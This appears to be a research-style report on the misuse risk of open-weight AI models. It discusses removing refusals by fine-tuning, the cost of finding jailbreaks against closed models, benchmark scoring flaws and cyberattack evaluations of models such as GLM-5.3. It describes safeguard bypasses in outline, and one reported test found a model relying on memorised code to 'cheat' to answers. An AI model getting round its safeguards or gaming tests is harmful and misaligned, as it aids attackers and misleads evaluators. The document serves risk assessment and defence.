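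Hadley wants developers to try removing their own models' guardrails before release and publish the results, and knows of no major open-weight release that has come with such a test. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss when it deliberately trained dangerous versions and reported how capable they were. But it was measuring what an altered model could do rather than how much work it takes to alter one, which is what Hadley wants to know. Some researchers are trying to make altering models much harder, but ordinary refusal training does little to stop someone who has the weights.

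### Models that arrive with their refusals removed

Most people who want an unrestricted model can download one already tuned to lack safeguards. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted about 7,000 of these, according to Casper (2025) in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*.

People were already publishing altered models in 2023. Gade and colleagues kept theirs private, but they compared it with WizardLM-uncensored, an altered Llama 2 that was already on Hugging Face and refused only 13% of their 520 harmful instructions. *Badllama 3* points out that an attacker could also distribute only the changes, as an add-on of under 100 megabytes that other people could attach to their own copy of the original model.

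Only one person has to pay to remove a model's refusals, because others can download the result. If that person spends $200 and 1,000 people download the modified model, the cost comes to 20 cents per download, and none of the 1,000 needs to know how the refusals were removed. The number of models on Hugging Face doesn't show how capable they are or how many people use them, but there is some evidence of real use. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a January 2026 Reuters report by Vicens, describes thousands of servers running open models outside the control of the major AI platforms, with guardrails removed in hundreds of cases.

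### A test with terrorism-related requests

Hadley's article in CTC Sentinel reports results for two of these ready-made models. The results come from a pilot benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, four closed and 23 open-weight. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorist activity. They wrote each request in three versions, in which the user declared a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

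The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals. Another 15% opened with a warning or refusal but still supplied the material, so a test that checked only for words of refusal would have misclassified them. The testers judged that about a third of all answers gave real help beyond an ordinary web search. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research, with the technical content unchanged, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

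How often the models refused also varied by subject. They refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security and about planning or carrying out tasks autonomously. Hadley suspects developers built their guardrails around the questions they expected.

The overall figures include the two altered models, which makes the others look worse. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 fully refused about 61% of them, compared with 57% overall. The gap between these models and the altered ones is still very large, but two models are a tiny sample. Hadley says the testers compared the altered models with their standard counterparts but does not give the counterparts' scores. Without those scores, one can't tell how much of the 89% and 100% came from removing safeguards and how much from models that were already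 permissive.

The pilot used only text, gave each model one chance to answer, and included no jailbreaks or follow-up questions. It covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list. Hadley treats every figure as a lower bound, which makes sense for a determined attacker, who would keep trying. The figures are less convincing as a lower bound on how often safeguards fail in ordinary use, since some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth and have good reason to ask.

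Hadley also concludes that "open against closed is not the fault line". Claude and Falcon3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, followed closely by MiniMax's. This conclusion is fair for models with intact guardrails, although only four of the 27 models were closed. It does not apply to models whose guardrails have been removed, which Hadley regards as the larger problem.

### Jailbreaks of closed models

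Defenders of open weights often reply that closed models get jailbroken too. The best test of this argument so far is FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak for each of four closed models. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks.

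| Closed model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every domain; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines the building blocks of known jailbreaks and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models. The estimates assume a low-effort attacker, but FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. It also held back some of its attacks, so the two stronger models may be less secure than they look.

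The leaderboard supports the reply for two of the four models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July 2026, an attacker who needed no more capability than these models offered had little reason to alter an open-weight model, at least if the developer didn't notice the attack. The reply is much weaker for the other two models, whose safeguards held against the same attacks at an estimated cost more than 200 times Grok's.

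A closed developer can also fix the weaknesses that testers find. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that its testers got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards and that OpenAI was able to fix the weakness before releasing the model. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found for the leaderboard belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence.

Besides the DeepSeek model, Murphy and colleagues retrained three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, through services that let customers customise a private version. All three ended up with harmfulness scores above 80%, despite the companies' restrictions on training data. Keeping the weights closed did not protect these models once outsiders could train them. But the researchers add that the companies could have stopped the attacks used in the experiments by running a simple filter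 on the models' answers on their own servers.

A developer may not fix a weakness even when it can. In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues broke through the refusals of DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's own paid service, where the company could have screened requests and answers. They used three jailbreaks. The public one took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time, and the other two took about 45 and 150 minutes. The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

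Moonshot was slow to respond to a similar warning. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) reports that the security company Mindgard jailbroke two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and emailed Moonshot on 27 July. Moonshot made contact only after the BBC approached it in September. It then said it welcomed outside scrutiny and began an internal review. By then, K3's weights had been public for more than a month.

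### Why a success rate and a price are different

Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" in internal tests, which may well be true. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that this newer Moonshot model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when a bypass was used.

It would be tempting to set that 99.4% beside the leaderboard's prices and conclude that Kimi is far less secure than Claude. The two figures measure different things, however. The 99.4% is an attack success rate, which takes a working bypass as given, while the leaderboard's prices are estimates of what it costs to find one. As a simplification, suppose each attempt to find a jailbreak costs $c$ and has an independent chance $q$ of producing one that clears the three-quarters mark. The expected cost of the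 search is then

$$\frac{c}{q}$$

For illustration, if each attempt cost $2 and had a 1 in 50 chance of finding a jailbreak, the average price of finding one would be $100. That price would be the same whether the jailbreak then worked on 76% of requests or 99%. If a model's only working jailbreak is very hard to find, the price could therefore be high even if the jailbreak works on 99% of requests.

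The price of removing an open model's safeguards is a third quantity, because it buys an altered model that keeps working for as long as anyone has a copy, while a jailbreak of a closed model may stop working the day after the developer learns of it. The leaderboard's prices also leave out the value of a skilled attacker's time, and FAR.AI cautions that these prices measure how hard an attack is to find with its own toolkit, not what anyone would pay for one.

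FAR.AI's July comparison included no open-weight models. Testing Kimi or DeepSeek with the same toolkit would show more fairly how their refusals compare with those of closed models. A good score would still offer limited reassurance, because an attacker with the weights could remove the refusals instead if that were cheaper than finding a jailbreak. If removing refusals cost $200, an open-weight model whose jailbreaks cost $14,000 to find would be no harder to misuse than one whose jailbreaks cost $200.

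## What a jailbreak shows about risk

Struppek and colleagues measured a compliance rate of up to 99.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This shows that the model answered, but not that its answers were correct and usable or that they made harm more likely. The argument's fourth premise is that the capabilities add real danger, but most published jailbreak tests measure only whether the model answered, and some measure that badly.

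### How researchers score an attack

To calculate an attack success rate, a tester takes $n$ harmful requests, allows up to $K$ attempts at each, and has a grader $J$ mark every answer 1 for success or 0 for failure:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k \le K} J(\text{request}_i, \text{answer}_{i,k})$$

A jailbreak's success rate, measured as the share of requests that produced at least one success, rises with the number of attempts even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts will include at least one success 98% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study sampled 392 answers per request for its own method and one for the rival.

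The requests can also be misleading. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests includes a question about using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the set's political category clearly broke OpenAI's rules.

Graders overcount successes mainly because many of them count any answer that isn't a refusal, whether or not it helps. The crudest only search for refusal phrases, as in the first test that Gade and colleagues ran. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack based on translation succeeded in 96.0% of cases by that method, but in 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

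Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared graders with human judgement. Five people rated 1,361 answers, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). Matching refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, about half the scale. The researchers' own grader overrated them by only 0.01. It scores each answer as

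$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two scores run from 0 to 1. A vague or incoherent answer therefore scores close to zero, just as a refusal does.

Better graders still make mistakes on hard cases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on 330 answers that were not refusals. Human annotators had judged only 73 of these answers to be successful jailbreaks. When a widely used grader from JailbreakBench labeled an answer a success, it was correct 64.7% of the time. The best of the six mislabeled 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successes.

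Such errors matter most when real successes are rare. If a grader recognises a share $t$ of true successes and wrongly passes a share $w$ of failures, then an attack with a true success rate of $\alpha$ will on average appear to have a rate of

$$t\alpha + w(1 - \alpha)$$

With invented values of 90% for $t$ and 10% for $w$, an attack that works 2% of the time would appear to work 11.6% of the time. The error rates can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two equally vulnerable models appear to have success rates of 46% and 60%, although the grader is 80% accurate on both.

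Even a perfect grader would not measure how much danger a model adds, because Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. Such answers are easy to check and safe to publish, but a model with a perfect score may have saved its user no more than an hour's work.

### How much ability a jailbreak costs

A jailbroken model may also answer worse than it otherwise would. This is hard to measure on real weapons questions because few people can judge the answers and testers rarely have a version of the model without safeguards for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to decline mathematics or biology questions, then tried eight jailbreaks on them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded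 school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's own refusals.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

$A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't count as errors.

Before it was jailbroken, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks did almost no damage, and an attack's success rate was a poor guide to how much accuracy the model lost. Some attacks on Claude got an answer more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. An attack can therefore succeed almost every time while the model gets many of its answers wrong.

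This offers little reassurance about open-weight models. Nikolić and colleagues also retrained their models to undo the refusals, which anyone with the weights can do, and accuracy barely changed.

Jailbreaks also seem to reduce the performance of more capable models less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7% on average, and only 2% under the strongest known jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers.

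Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. The results may differ because many of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study disguise the request, and the stronger Claude models were better at deciphering it. Anthropic's researchers also tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best result, as a patient attacker might.

The tax was higher on harder tasks. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test with a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less useful.

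### From an answer to a harm

A simple model puts these pieces together. The expected number of successful misuses is

$$H = N \times c \times a \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $c$ the chance that the model complies, $a$ the chance that its help is good enough, and $f$ the chance that the person then completes the act.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a capable, well-guarded model for help with a crime. If it complies 1% of the time and 30% of its answers are good enough, 3 people get adequate help. Now suppose they ask a weaker model whose safeguards have been removed. If it complies 99% of the time and only 10% of its answers are good enough, 99 people get adequate help. If none of the weaker model's answers were good enough, nobody would get adequate help, however often it complied.

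The last factor, $f$, varies widely between crimes. Someone with a convincing phishing email has little left to do except send it, but someone with correct instructions for growing a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If one in a hundred people who got adequate help completed the crime, the two models would lead to 0.03 and 0.99 expected crimes respectively.

The formula treats the factors as separate, but they affect one another. People whom a model refuses may ask again, and those able to remove a model's safeguards may also be better at carrying out the crime. More importantly, $H$ includes people who would have succeeded anyway. The harm that the model adds is

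$$\Delta H = N \times (P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}})$$

where the two probabilities are a person's chance of success with and without the model. If 90 of the 99 people could have found equally good help with a search engine, the model gave only nine people something they lacked.

### Testing a model as if its refusals were gone

Once somebody has removed an open-weight model's refusals, $c$ is close to 1 for everyone who uses the altered copy. The danger then depends on how good the model's help is and what people can do with it. Yet developers of open-weight models have often assessed harm by reporting how frequently the model refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests the released version, which a determined attacker will change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research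 Priorities* (2026) likewise says that worst-case assessments must consider what a model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI conducted the study behind the company's decision to release gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but not build one like it from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with access to a web browser, and the other in cyberattacks.

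For comparison, they used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals and also compared the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
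| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Diagnosing failed experiments | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The test of long answers shows why refusals are a poor measure of risk. The version OpenAI meant to release scored zero because it declined to answer. After retraining, the model scored above the researchers' approximate figure for human experts, though it still fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

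Cyber training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. None of the models could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cyber test, so a lack of skill limited its results.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available in open models but would not substantially advance it. They had not retrained the rival open models, and on one test they used jailbreaks to get past those models' refusals, which may have lowered the models' scores. Both choices probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which supports the conclusion that it added little but also means the study underestimates how dangerous the existing models were.

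The absolute result is less certain. OpenAI's training data was small and incomplete, its software for running the model as an agent was simple, and attackers will have years to do better. The margins were also narrow. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of estimated expert performance on the test of unwritten practical knowledge.

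METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. OpenAI at least partly addressed the six recommendations METR considered urgent, but it has not published clear criteria for what counts as "High" capability. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they cannot check whether o3 was as far from dangerous as OpenAI believed.

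METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review did not cover an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

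### Marginal risk, step by step

The comparison with other open models is an estimate of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk of this kind exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
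4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk or get past those defences.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They worked through two examples and came to opposite conclusions.

| | Finding software vulnerabilities automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping; one bot had made over 100,000 images |
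| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is widespread |
| What open models add | No known malicious use | Non-experts can depict a specific person; several documented cases of harm |
| New defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on ordinary devices |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

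The first conclusion dates from February 2024 and depends partly on an absence of known cases, so it would need reassessing for the much more capable models of 2026. The same applies to two early studies that Kapoor and colleagues cite, in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack compared with the internet.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse had incomplete risk assessments when checked against the six steps. On their own, those six studies could not show that open models had increased the risk, though their findings may still be correct. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that most research still did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models.

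The framework is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that it doesn't compare the benefits of a release with its risks, and can't be used to assess dangers nobody has thought of.

### When every release looks harmless

Critics object that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a developer holds back any model that scores more than 5 points above existing open models on some measure of dangerous ability. Ten successive releases that add 3 points each would all pass, although together they add 30. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem in their own approach and recommend also considering a model's absolute risk.

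Model releases can also be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose a crime has three stages and an amateur has a 10% chance of succeeding at each, and so a 0.1% chance of completing all three. Three models are then released in turn, and each raises the chance of success at a different stage to 90%.

| | Chance of completing the crime | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 0.1% | |
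| After the first | 0.9% | 0.8 points |
| After the second | 8.1% | 7.2 points |
| After the third | 72.9% | 64.8 points |

All three releases contribute equally to the final danger. The first looks nearly harmless and the third disastrous only because of the order in which they happened to come out. By the time anyone can see this, nobody can withdraw the first two.

A comparison made on release day can also miss what happens later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that further training by other people can weaken a model's protections, and it recommends that developers specify in advance what would trigger a new evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A comparison of the models' abilities would not reveal that risk.

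Defenders of marginal risk can reply, among other things, that Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the present, including hypothetical ones. An assessor could therefore compare every new model with the open models available on a fixed date, and the ten small steps would then show up as 30 points.

Defences can also improve between releases. Open models trail closed ones in cyber capability by months, and the UK AI Security Institute describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. How much this helps depends on the threat. A company can often fix a software flaw within weeks, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

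A developer can also reply that it controls only its own release, and that holding its model back would not remove the ones already available. That is a fair answer for a single company, but a government can set rules for all developers, so it has reason to consider the whole series of releases.

An assessment of the marginal risk from a model copied from a closed one can depend on the choice of baseline. If the copy only matches the closed model's abilities, comparing their test scores would show no marginal risk, however dangerous the closed model was. But the copy changes who can use those abilities. The estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggest that jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 costs far more than jailbreaking Grok 4.5. An open-weight model as capable as Fable would therefore remove a substantial obstacle to misuse, while one as capable as Grok would remove a much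 smaller one, at least until Grok's developer improved its safeguards.

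## How dangerous current open-weight models are

An open-weight model can help with misuse only if it is good at the task. Testers have measured this best for cyberattacks. By September 2026, one open-weight model could write working attacks about as often as a closed model that Anthropic had withheld from the general public five months earlier because of its hacking skill. There is much less evidence on biological and chemical weapons.

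### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It matched each leading open-weight model with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. The gap was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

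The estimate comes from two kinds of test on two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the first, the models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 needed only a technical background, and the hardest 8 would normally need someone with at least ten years in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

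The second kind of test uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

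The institute gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. CAISI, its American counterpart, ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. It judged the model's overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was somewhat closer to the best closed models in hacking than in general ability.

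The open-weight models were also cheaper to run, at their developers' advertised prices.

| Open-weight model | Closed model compared | Cost per short task that both always solved | Cost of one long attempt on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | $6.12 against $15.17 | About $46 against $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | $0.28 against $12.50 | $1.19 against $85 |

The institute gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help with steps the model sometimes gets right, but not with steps it can't do at all.

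### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the best closed models. Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI examined it together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights, and reported their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

Their main test was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. To attack a program, an attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner never intended. ExploitBench gives the model one of 41 known flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and records how far it gets towards a full exploit. Crashing the program is an early stage, and the last is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

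| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 might still be able to write a full exploit, despite scoring zero out of 41. A model with a 7% chance of success on each flaw would score zero about one time in twenty, but chance can't explain the gap between 0 and 20.

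K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven out of ten. One success in ten is a very rough measurement, compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Suppose it really is 10%. An attacker who can keep trying then has a chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts of

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^n$$

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and a 90% chance after 22. A model that succeeds seven times in ten passes 90% after two. On a test like this one, repeated attempts can make up for a good deal of unreliability. They would help less against a real company, whose security staff might notice the failures.

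"The Last Ones" has no such staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it initial access and directed it to attack.

These features make every model look more dangerous than it might be in practice, but other features of the tests may make open-weight models look less capable than they are. The UK AI Security Institute did not tune its software to get the best out of GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the two institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The testers also did not train K3 further on hacking or build better software around it, as someone who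 downloads it could.

The institutes also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so K3 could be more useful to a criminal even though it is weaker at hacking.

K3's results fit the gap of 4 to 7 months, which would put it level with closed models from between December 2025 and March 2026. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that the UK institute had ever recorded. The institute warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. Within weeks, Z.ai announced a model that had at least partly repeated it.

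### GLM-5.3

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls.

Z.ai compared the model with Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without cyber safeguards that only vetted organisations can use. Baptista and Chen give the results:

| Test by Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
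|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| The same, in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. It also gained less from extra time, completing 25 more tasks in the last four hours of the timed test, while Mythos 5 completed 66. Still, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, far above the 24% that government testers had measured for GLM-5.2, released two months earlier.

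CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Twelve days later, Anthropic published a more alarming analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done in April. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts (about 12%), compared with 56 (about 14%) for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance, so GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Anthropic's April model on this test, though by Z.ai's own figures it was well behind the newer Mythos 5.

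Anyone can download GLM-5.3, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which left attackers with no easy way to get its abilities.

Its safeguards are weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. These attack success rates have the usual limits, but there is also a separate measurement of what the model can do once it complies. An attacker could also remove the refusals altogether, which a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China estimates would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. That is far more than the few dollars reported in *Badllama 3* for a much smaller model in 2024, but still cheap for a criminal group.

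GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than Kimi K3, though reports of its size differ. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion weights, while eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives 700 billion for the base model. If each weight takes up as much space as one in gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.3 would need three to six high-end processors, compared with roughly two dozen for K3.

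Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once.

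GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but it failed most of them on every attempt. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trails the leading models. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3.

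### What the scores may overstate

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws the testers had planted in open-source software. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, either for an early clue or only to confirm what it had already found. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already in the model's weights.

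Other tests built on public code could have the same weakness, including ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws all come from a widely used open-source component. High scores on these tests may therefore exaggerate how well a model would do against software it has never seen. Irregular found that closed models also relied on memory, so the problem probably distorts the gap between open and closed models less than it distorts the absolute scores. A model that remembers published flaws can still use them in real attacks, because many organisations are slow to install security updates.

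The choice of test also affects estimates of the gap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked alike on many early tests because both scored near the maximum, and that harder tests such as ExploitBench later showed a large difference in their ability to write exploits. The same may be true of GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, which scored less than a point apart on CyberGym but almost 24 points apart on ExploitBench.

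On Epoch's index, which combines many tests, GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview implies a gap of under five months. The House Homeland Security Committee asserts that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, a claim that Anthropic's test supports but Epoch's index does not. None of these estimates suggests that open-weight models have caught up or are a year behind.

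### Whether GLM-5.3's skill was copied

Z.ai is one of the six companies that the US security agencies accused in September of distilling American models. Anthropic had separately accused it of targeting Fable's cyberattack skills in particular.

GLM-5.3 may not have learned hacking from them. Axios reports that Z.ai says it trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to eWeek, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. The large improvement between the two must therefore have come from later training, when a laboratory would do this kind of practice but would also usually distil. Practice and distillation can overlap, since Anthropic alleges that Z.ai had Claude write practice tasks and the tests for checking them.

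The best evidence against simple copying is Anthropic's statement that it has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview. If it missed none, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits without training on its answers. Z.ai may have gained general coding and reasoning skill from other Claude models, but it would have had to develop the ability to write working exploits itself.

### Whether distilled models fail on the hardest tasks

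The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can appear comparable on selected tests. If so, the first premise of the argument would matter less, because the copies would lack the most dangerous abilities.

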